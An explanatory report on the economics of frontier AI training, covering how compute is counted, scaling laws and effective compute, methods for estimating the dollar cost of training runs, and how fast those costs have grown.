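# Can Frontier AI Training Remain Affordable, and Could AI Itself Lower the Cost?

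## What frontier training is and why its cost could become a limit

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, and training is the computation that produces them. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train these models on large clusters of specialised chips. Since about 2012, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, so the cost of those runs has risen steeply. It has also grown faster than the world economy, which no expense can do forever. How long the rise can last depends on the price of computation, training methods and the revenue from AI, all of which AI itself may come to affect.

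Because capability is hard to rank, researchers often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released. This threshold rises as training runs grow, so a run the size of the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, which qualified in March 2023, would fall well short today. The paper estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, counting energy and the part of the hardware's value that the run used up.

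### How training works

A language model is a neural network, a long series of additions and multiplications that turns input text into a prediction. Adjustable numbers called parameters determine the result, and training is the process of setting them.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the network assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The error is 0.69 if the network gave the word a 50% chance and 3.0 if it gave it a 5% chance. The average error over many tokens is the pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy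 or log-perplexity. An algorithm then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have altered the loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process on the next batch of text. Developers also compute the loss on text kept out of training, to check that the network has learned more than the particular texts it saw.

The network learns grammar and chemistry because they help it predict text, without anyone programming them in. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this process as training a compressor. The two descriptions are equivalent because a system that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits.

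A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers train it further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The grader might be a program that runs the model's code or checks its answer to a mathematics problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage.

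Reinforcement learning can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same pattern over a longer period, in which OpenAI's base models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, barely improved on pretraining loss in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then began to improve quickly. Pretraining loss is therefore a partial measure of progress. It is also hard to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens differently and test on different data.

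Both stages use up the same resource, arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) shows how to count them for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. One image required 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, which is 1.5 billion operations. Working out the parameter changes roughly triples that. AlexNet's developers ran through 1.2 million images 90 times, which brings the total to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as many. An ordinary laptop would need some 30 million years to perform twice that number, by the reckoning in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

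### Why developers keep adding compute

Developers pay for more training compute because the effect on loss is unusually regular. In 2020 Kaplan and several colleagues, in a paper that the podcast CoRecursive uses to explain the appeal of adding chips, showed that loss falls as a power law in compute, in the amount of data and in the number of parameters. For compute, a power law has the form

loss = A × (compute)^(−α),

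where A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of actual runs. Regularities of this kind are known as scaling laws.

The formula implies diminishing returns. If α were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a run with a loss of 3.00 would improve to 2.67 with 10 times the compute, 2.38 with 100 times and 2.12 with 1,000 times. Each improvement is slightly smaller than the last, even though each requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute. Other values of α give different numbers, but each further step still multiplies the compute required. Real text is also partly and inherently unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero.

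Developers pay for such small reductions in loss mainly because they have gone along with large gains in what models can do. Lorica mentions reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Scaling laws also make a large investment less risky, because developers can test a method in small runs, extend the curve and forecast how strong a large pretrained model will be before they commit the money. The curve does not show the practical value of reaching a given loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. A developer may be able to forecast the loss after the next tenfold increase quite precisely and still have only a rough idea of what customers will pay for the resulting model.

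Reinforcement learning postponed the expense of scaling but did not remove it. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI instead gave it less pretraining than GPT-4.5. Transformer gives two reasons. A run of that size would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company needed them to serve users and run experiments, and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. But spending on reinforcement learning then grew so quickly that it began to approach the cost of pretraining. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected this. He wrote that pretraining was on hold until reasoning reached "log-linear returns", meaning equal gains each time compute is multiplied by the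 same factor.

### Effective compute

The same number of operations achieves more as methods and data improve. This gain, called algorithmic efficiency, is measured by the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, compares accounting for it to correcting old prices for inflation, since a unit of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012. In their data, matching AlexNet's performance eventually took 44 times less compute than training the original had.

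Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement by multiplying them. If a company uses four times as much training compute as it did in a base year, and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times as high. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old methods on twelve times the base-year compute.

The figure is useful but rough, because efficiency improves at different rates for different tasks. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving over three years in machine translation and an eightfold saving in one year for systems that play Go. A comparison at a fixed level of ability also leaves out the value of reaching a new level, which older methods might not have reached on any realistic budget.

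If training methods become three times as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model with a third of the compute, or use the same compute to train a better one. Frontier companies have mostly chosen to train better models, and have increased compute as well. As a result, the cost of training a model to a given level of ability can fall quickly while the cost of training the best model keeps rising.

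### When cost grows faster than the economy

The cost of a run is the number of operations it takes divided by the number of operations that a dollar buys. The growth rates follow from this:

growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in price-performance.

Price-performance is the computing power obtained per dollar of hardware. If compute grows by a factor of 4 while price-performance grows by a factor of 1.5, cost grows by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7. This calculation is exact as long as the other things that determine the price of an operation stay constant, such as energy prices and utilisation (the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves). Measured rates fit reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives yearly growth factors of 5 for compute and 1.49 for price-performance, which imply a factor of 3.4 for cost. The reported factor is 3.5, although the figures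 cover different periods.

Algorithmic efficiency does not appear in the equation, because the equation takes the amount of compute as given. It comes in when the goal is a certain amount of effective compute:

growth in cost = growth in effective compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in price-performance).

With the numbers above, that is 12 ÷ (3 × 1.5), again 2.7. For the same twelvefold gain at no extra cost, the improvements in efficiency and price-performance would have to multiply to 12.

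If the cost of the largest training run doubles every year while economic output grows by 3%, the run's share of output multiplies by 2 ÷ 1.03 = 1.94 each year. A run that starts at 0.001% of output reaches 1% in a little over ten years. Starting from a share ten times smaller delays this by only about three and a half years. Under exponential growth, the rates matter far more than the starting point, so training's small share of the economy today is little reassurance. The share cannot exceed 100%, and the practical ceiling is far lower, because the economy must also produce food and other necessities, and chips and power stations take time to build.

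### From the 2018 debate to three possible outcomes

This way of looking at the problem goes back to May 2018, when OpenAI reported that the compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced sevenfold growth. Better chips accounted for part of the increase, but most came from researchers using more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI accepted that cost would eventually limit this growth. It thought the absolute limits were still far off, since the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, and that the trend could well continue for several more years.

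Two months later Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long "several more years" could be. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold in slightly under a year, while the price of computation took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The calculation contains a small error. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, so the cost was rising slightly faster.) Carey set the spending limit at either the yearly research budget of the largest technology companies or 1% of US output, roughly the scale of the Manhattan Project. Under these limits, the trend could continue for another 3.5 to 10 years, depending on who paid and how much cheaper specialised chips became.

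Growth has since slowed from about tenfold a year to the fivefold a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2020, though the two figures rest on different samples of models. Fivefold growth is still far faster than the economy's, so Carey's argument applies with later dates. The tension can resolve in three ways, and Carey's post contained a version of each.

One possibility is that scaling slows. Once developers reach the most they can or will spend, training compute grows only as fast as their budgets and price-performance allow. Progress could still continue. On a fixed budget, the gains in the earlier example would multiply effective compute by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, instead of 12. It is unclear whether efficiency would keep improving at its old rate, because the experiments that improve it also need compute.

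Training could also get cheaper through better chips or algorithms, but a one-time saving would only delay the limit. Carey considered hardware that cut the price of computation a thousandfold beyond the existing trend, and found that it would extend the trend by only three to four years. If costs doubled every year, the same saving would last ten years. Removing the limit would require savings that kept recurring, fast enough to keep costs from growing faster than income. AI systems that took over much of the research might achieve this.

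The last possibility is that income grows enough to pay for the rising cost of training. An AI company's revenue can grow much faster than the economy while the company is small relative to it. After that, revenue can keep growing at that pace only if total economic output grows faster too. Carey calculated that continuing the 2018 trend for much more than a decade would require output to grow tenfold or more every year, and called this "a really extreme scenario" that only extremely powerful AI could plausibly bring about.

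Cheaper training and faster economic growth would also reinforce each other. If training costs rose by 20% a year instead of doubling, an economy growing at 3% a year still could not afford them indefinitely, but one growing at 20% could, because the costs would remain a constant share of output.

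## How the cost of a training run is calculated

AI companies rarely publish what a training run cost, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. Two estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of twenty without either being wrong, because "the cost of training" can mean the value a run uses up, the rent for the chips, the price of the whole cluster, or everything the company spent to develop the model.

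### From operations to dollars

Most estimates start from chip-hours. One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for 100 hours use 100,000 of them, and so do 100 chips running for 1,000 hours. An outsider can therefore estimate the cost without knowing the size of the cluster. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, use this conversion:

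cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip could perform if it were never idle. Multiplying it by utilisation and by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives the number of operations one chip performs in an hour. Dividing the run's total operations by that number gives the chip-hours required.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good example because DeepSeek's technical report also contains the answer. The first step is to count the operations. For a language model the usual estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens. The 6 is the two operations per parameter for each token, tripled as in the AlexNet count. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

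6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek used H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections, and did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than the more common 16-bit ones. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed in this format at 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. They assume a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining. At 0.23, near the middle of that range, one chip performs

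1.513 × 10¹⁵ × 0.23 × 3,600 ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour,

and the run takes about 2.6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the price that DeepSeek assumed, this comes to $5.2 million. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining and 2.79 million with the later stages included, or $5.6 million in all.

The match is closer than the method deserves. Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and combining their two ranges gives these costs for the same run:

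| Utilisation | Chip-hours | At $1.50 | At $2.00 | At $3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4.0 million | $6.0 million | $8.0 million | $12.1 million |
| 0.23 | 2.6 million | $3.9 million | $5.2 million | $7.9 million |
| 0.35 | 1.7 million | $2.6 million | $3.4 million | $5.2 million |

The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, although the number of operations is the same in each case. For many commercial models, the number of operations is also uncertain because the developer has not published the number of parameters or tokens.

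Utilisation matters even more in reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, and chips run well below their peak speed when a model generates text. Denain and Wu put utilisation at this stage at 0.05 to 0.20 in the main text and 0.01 to 0.10 in the appendix. If we compare the middle of each range with the middle of the pretraining range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs between two and seven times as much as one in pretraining. A FLOP count that combines the two stages will therefore understate the cost of a model that had a lot of reinforcement learning, as recent ones have.

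The price of a chip-hour also depends on the contract. Anthropic stated in its amended stock-market filing that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The investment research firm Sacra estimates that the short-term compute cost $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion. The same run on the same chips could therefore cost noticeably more or less depending on how far ahead the company booked them.

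### Using, renting and buying the hardware

A company that owns its chips pays no hourly price, and it still has the chips when the run ends. For this case, Cottier and colleagues calculate an amortised cost, which counts only the value the hardware loses during the run. They assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, about 28% a year.

Nvidia's A100, the chip behind many models of the early 2020s, shows how this works. It sold for $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server raises the cost per chip by a factor of 1.66, and the network that links the servers raises it by a further 1.23, for a total of about $30,600. A year later the hardware is worth 72% of that, or about $22,200. The charge for each hour of use is then

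$22,200 × 0.322 ÷ 8,760 ≈ $0.82,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.322 is the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value at that moment. (Over a full year the loss is 28% and not 32.2%, because the rate applies to a shrinking value. For a run of a few weeks the difference is negligible.) Electricity comes on top. Cottier and colleagues calculate it from the chips' rated power, of which GPUs draw about 75% on average during training, plus 10% to 25% for cooling and power distribution.

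The simpler rental method multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud provider's price, normally the listed price for a three-year commitment. On average, the results are about twice the amortised costs. Rental prices cover the provider's buildings, staff and profit, which the amortised figure excludes. The method also tends to overstate what the largest developers pay, since they own their hardware or negotiate private terms.

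The upfront method counts the full purchase price of every chip, server and network link in the cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate this at $800 million for GPT-4, compared with an amortised cost of $40 million including energy. If GPT-4 followed the average ratio between the two hourly methods, renting would have cost roughly $80 million. The twentyfold gap between the purchase price and the amortised cost is about what one would expect, because an 80-day run on year-old hardware uses up about 5% of the original price.

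Which figure to use depends on the question. The amortised cost measures the resources that went into a model, so it is the one to compare with the revenue the model brings in over the years. The rental price is a better guide to what a newcomer without a cluster would pay. It is also easy to calculate, and it gives nearly the same growth rate over time as the amortised method. The purchase price shows how much capital a company must raise and put at risk before it can train anything. A developer could easily afford the $40 million for GPT-4's run but be unable to raise the $800 million needed to buy the hardware.

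These estimates are rough. For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for the amortised cost, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The purchase price is better known, to within a factor of two either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of chip-hours and the price of the chips. The assumed rate of depreciation matters little, because faster depreciation charges more of the hardware's value to the run but also leaves less value when the run begins. Varying the rate across the range that Cottier and colleagues considered plausible changed the costs by no more than 15% on average.

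The amortised and rental methods could be checked against real spending for only two models. BLOOM, an openly published language model with 176 billion parameters, had a grant of €3 million, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. The amortised method gave $0.8 million and the rental method $2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training log records a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The amortised method gave $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million. The amortised estimate was too low both times, which suggests that the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is more likely to be too low than too high, although two models far smaller than today's are weak evidence.

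### Chips, staff and energy

AI chips make up 44% of the amortised cost of a final training run, on average across the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues examined. Other server components account for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. These figures exclude salaries.

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a study that included salaries by covering the whole development of four models: GPT-3 (2020), OPT-175B (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and Google's Gemini Ultra (2023). In the summary, hardware for both the experiments and the final run makes up 47–67% of the total cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The later version of the full paper lowers the top of the hardware range to 64%.

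The staff portion is the least certain of these numbers. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors each model's developers named. For the three models other than Gemini Ultra, they assumed that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their working time on the model. They priced that time at a median of $330,000 a year. More than half of that pay can be company shares, whose value is hard to estimate in a young firm. Without shares, the staff portion falls to 19–33%. Gemini Ultra is at the top of the range partly because Google listed 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4, and partly because Google makes its own chips and gets them cheaply.

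Staff costs rose roughly in proportion to hardware costs from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The number of contributors rose from 25 to 284 and the amortised hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, while the staff share of development cost hardly changed. Two models from one company are too few to support a forecast, and Cottier and colleagues caution against basing one on them.

More recent figures come from two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their finances when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. According to a breakdown by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of the year. Staff, including employees who are not researchers, made up 25% and 28% of the two items combined, just under the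 older range.

The four-model breakdown leaves out data-centre buildings, data-centre staff, interest on money borrowed to buy chips, and the cost of acquiring training data. Including these would raise the total and lower each of the three percentages.

### The research behind the final run

Before the final training run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic data (training text that other models write), restart failed runs, and train some models that they never release. Someone who already knew the exact recipe could skip most of these steps, but the company that discovers the recipe has to pay for them.

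How much the work before the final training run adds depends on what is counted. Cottier and colleagues counted the work leading up to a given model and estimated that total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence was patchy. For GPT-3, the smaller versions alone bring the ratio of total to final-run compute to at least 1.14, and the developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, about 63% of the compute went into smaller models, which implies a ratio of about 2.7.

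Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with whole companies' research compute spending and found a much wider gap. Final runs for released models took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Total research compute spending was about 10, 4.4 and 8 times the cost of the final runs, all above Cottier and colleagues' range. The two results are compatible because a company's research budget also pays for basic research and for projects that never contribute to a released model. The companies' figures are also more recent, and research habits may have changed.

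For the OpenAI share, Denain and Wu relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate of about $5 billion for research compute, of which some $500 million went to final runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took a year's spending on research compute from the stock-market documents, $141 million and $216 million respectively. They matched this spending to the models each company released in a twelve-month period starting one quarter later, since a company pays for research some months before a release. Then they converted each model's training compute into dollars with the formula above. To see how uncertain the results were, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing utilisation, price and any unknown amounts of compute at random from plausible ranges.

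These estimates are very uncertain. One MiniMax model, the video generator Hailuo 02, could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, or 4% to 36% of the company's research compute spending. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the total research budget used to calculate it still includes the work on Hailuo. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its $216 million covers only compute services bought from other firms and not the hardware it owns.

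The shares also measure spending rather than arithmetic operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because of debugging, failed jobs and waiting between tests, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Denain and Wu expected that companies trailing the frontier would spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to show whether it is right, and only one of them was at the frontier. There is stronger evidence that final runs are a minority of research spending, since even the top of the range for MiniMax without Hailuo is below a quarter. For frontier companies, however, that evidence is a single estimate for one year.

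### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for training V3 became famous in early 2025 as a sign that frontier-level AI had become cheap. It is a rental-method estimate of the cost of the final run, calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining accounts for about 96% of the hours. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s rather than on rented chips.

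DeepSeek's technical report acknowledges the main omission, which is the cost of earlier research and of experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes staff and the purchase of the cluster. Even at the $30,600 per chip calculated above for the older A100, 2,048 chips would cost about $63 million, eleven times the headline figure. If V3's final run took the same share of research compute spending as final runs did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the research compute behind it would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. This range is only illustrative, because DeepSeek has not published its research budget.

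These points don't make the $5.6 million figure wrong, but comparing it with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 is misleading because the two figures cover different kinds of spending. A closer comparison is the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final training runs that year, although that paid for several models. Neither company's accounts show how much of the remaining difference comes from better methods.

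### What Anthropic's filing adds

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market filings by OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and Anthropic would make such estimates easier. Anthropic published its filing on October 26, 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This is the company's own figure, but it combines spending on compute for developing models and for serving customers.

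Subtracting the cost of serving customers from Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense gives a rough estimate of what it spent on research compute. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the same six months. If all of that was compute, about $6.5 billion remains, most of it presumably for research. Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing, but this is more than Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other research costs.

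If final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of the $6.5 billion, as at the three companies above, Anthropic spent roughly $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion on them in half a year, spread over all the models it was preparing. Anthropic's real share could lie outside that range, particularly if reinforcement learning has changed the balance between experiments and final runs since 2024. Even at the upper end of the range, more than three-quarters of the money would have gone to work that estimates of a final training run exclude.

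## How fast training costs have grown

The cost of the largest AI training runs has grown by a factor of roughly 2.4 to 3.5 a year, depending on which years and models researchers include. Over five years, the lower rate makes a run about 80 times as expensive and the higher rate about 525 times. Epoch AI produced all the main estimates, one of them with Stanford University, using successive versions of the same database. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

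### The main estimates

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) covers the widest range, 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Ben Cottier estimated each system's cost by dividing its training compute by the number of operations that a dollar of hardware bought at the time. He derived that number from the price-performance of 470 graphics chips, which had doubled about every two and a half years. He also assumed that developers reached 35% utilisation and replaced their chips after two years. If one of these assumptions is wrong by the same factor for every system, all the costs change proportionally and the growth rate stays the same.

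On average, cost grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). Most of these systems were far from the frontier, however, and the fitted trend runs from 2 cents in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. For 25 "large-scale" systems, which used unusually large amounts of compute for their time, cost grew by a factor of only 1.6 a year.

Cottier and colleagues (2024) looked only at models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release. They found enough information to estimate the amortised cost of 41 such models, published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and fitted a trend in which costs grew 2.4-fold a year. The first version of the study had up to 45 models and gave the same rate. Individual costs vary widely around the trend, which accounts for 58% of their variation on a logarithmic scale.

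Epoch AI currently publishes the fastest rate, a factor of 3.5 a year, alongside its compute trend for frontier language models since 2020.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Yearly growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2023), all systems | 124 | 2009–2022 | 3.1 | 2.3–3.6 |
| Epoch AI (2023), large-scale systems | 25 | 2015–2022 | 1.6 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Cottier and colleagues, amortised cost | 41 | 2015–2023 | 2.4 | 2.0–2.9 |
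| The same, without models trained on Google's chips | 22 | 2015–2023 | 3.0 | 2.4–3.7 |
| The same study, rental cost | 36 | 2015–2023 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.1 |
| The same study, purchase price of the hardware | 40 | 2015–2023 | 2.5 | 2.1–3.0 |
| Epoch AI (November 2026) | not stated | since 2020 | 3.5 | not stated |

### Compute growth and chip prices

In April 2024, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Fortune that costs roughly tripled each year, because compute requirements grew by a factor of 4 and efficiency by a factor of 1.3 (Meyer 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). That efficiency gain matches the doubling every two and a half years in the 2023 study. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put compute growth at a factor of 4 to 5 a year between 2010 and May 2024, which, divided by the same efficiency gain, implies that costs grew by a factor of 3.1 to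 3.8 a year.

That is more than the 2.4 that Cottier and colleagues measured. Much of the gap probably comes from the 1.3, which is too low for the chips that trained these models. Such trends usually compare chips on 32-bit calculations, but AI developers moved to 16-bit numbers, and Nvidia added circuits designed for them. Cottier and colleagues list Nvidia's P100 at $5,699 in 2016. It could perform 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 3.3 billion per dollar. They list the A100 at $15,000 in 2020, and it could perform 312 trillion, or 20.8 billion per dollar. This is a 6.2-fold improvement in 3.9 years, or a factor of 1.6 a year. Dividing 4 to 5 by 1.6 gives cost growth of 2.5 to 3.1, much closer to the measured rate.

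Epoch AI's latest growth factors, 5 for compute and 1.49 for price-performance, fit its reported cost growth better, but both are uncertain. Its 90% intervals are 4 to 6 for compute and 1.36 to 1.66 for price-performance. Combining the ends of these intervals gives cost growth factors from 2.4 to 4.4, so the current data do not rule out the older, slower rate.

To calculate price-performance, Epoch AI adds up the peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter, across 24 types of AI chip, and divides it by what the buyers paid. The result rose by 49% a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is some 200 times as powerful. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which over nine years is also a rise of about 49% a year.

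Until mid-2024, chip performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, costs would have grown by a factor of 4.7 a year in the first period and 2.5 in the second. Actual costs follow chip sales less closely, because developers keep using older chips. xAI, for example, trained Grok 4 on H100s, which predate Blackwell.

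Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger clusters as the most important source of growth in compute since 2018, with longer training runs and faster chips also contributing. Training times have grown by a factor of about 1.2 a year. If amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the clusters must have become about twice as expensive each year, since 1.2 × 2 = 2.4.

### What the estimates depend on

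Estimates of cost growth depend heavily on which models count as frontier. The growth factors of 1.6 for large-scale systems and 2.4 for frontier models both describe expensive models since late 2015. The data behind the slower estimate start with a few extreme cases, such as Google DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which make later models look less exceptional. They also end in mid-2022, before GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A study that begins with an unusually expensive model or ends just before one will find slower growth, and with 25 models, a few such cases can change the trend substantially.

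By contrast, Cottier and colleagues found similar growth whether they chose the top 3, 5, 10 or 20 models at each release date. Assuming faster or slower depreciation did not significantly change the growth rate, and changing the assumed dates on which developers bought their hardware and began training had no effect. Inflation of 3% a year would raise a real growth factor of 2.4 only to about 2.5.

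The price of the chips matters more, especially for Google. Google did not sell its own AI chips, called TPUs, during the study period, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of each one. They settled on about $5,000, between a low estimate based on manufacturing costs and a high one based on comparable Nvidia chips. Excluding the TPU-trained models raises the estimated growth rate from 2.4 to 3.0 times a year. Part of the difference is real, because a company that makes its own chips does not pay Nvidia's profit margin. In late 2025, according to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. But this compares Google's procurement cost with Nvidia's selling price, and an outside buyer would have got less performance per dollar from the TPU than Google did.

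Ranking models by compute can also leave out the most capable ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over the same period, the trend for the most compute-intensive models was fivefold growth a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than these leading models but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks. The cost of training the largest model can therefore rise even when the most capable model costs about the same to train as before.

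Undisclosed compute is making cost growth harder to measure. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, although OpenAI has since announced a run larger than any of its previous ones. If the biggest recent runs are missing from the data, cost growth will appear to slow even if it hasn't.

The shift to reinforcement learning adds to the uncertainty. Each operation costs more in reinforcement learning, so a trend based on operations alone will understate the growth in cost. If a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, part of the large model's training cost should arguably count toward the smaller one, but the usual estimates leave it out.

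### How past forecasts turned out

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expected much faster growth than the historical trend. In August 2023, according to Meyer, Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model." In April 2024, he still expected a run of close to $1 billion that year, but thought runs of up to $10 billion might take until about 2026.

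No public estimate for a model of 2024 or 2025 reaches $1 billion:

- OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on all its final training runs together, including GPT-4.5, by the Epoch AI estimate in the previous section.
- For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI uses $200 million as an illustration and elsewhere suggests slightly less than $500 million.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a statement from the company that Willison (2025) relayed. That is about what GPT-4 had cost two years earlier. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.
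- Grok 4 cost about $490 million, by Epoch AI's estimate.

The Grok 4 figure is the highest of these. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and priced them at a rental rate of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on hardware depreciation and electricity, gave the same total. Both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours, which rests largely on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the total is right.

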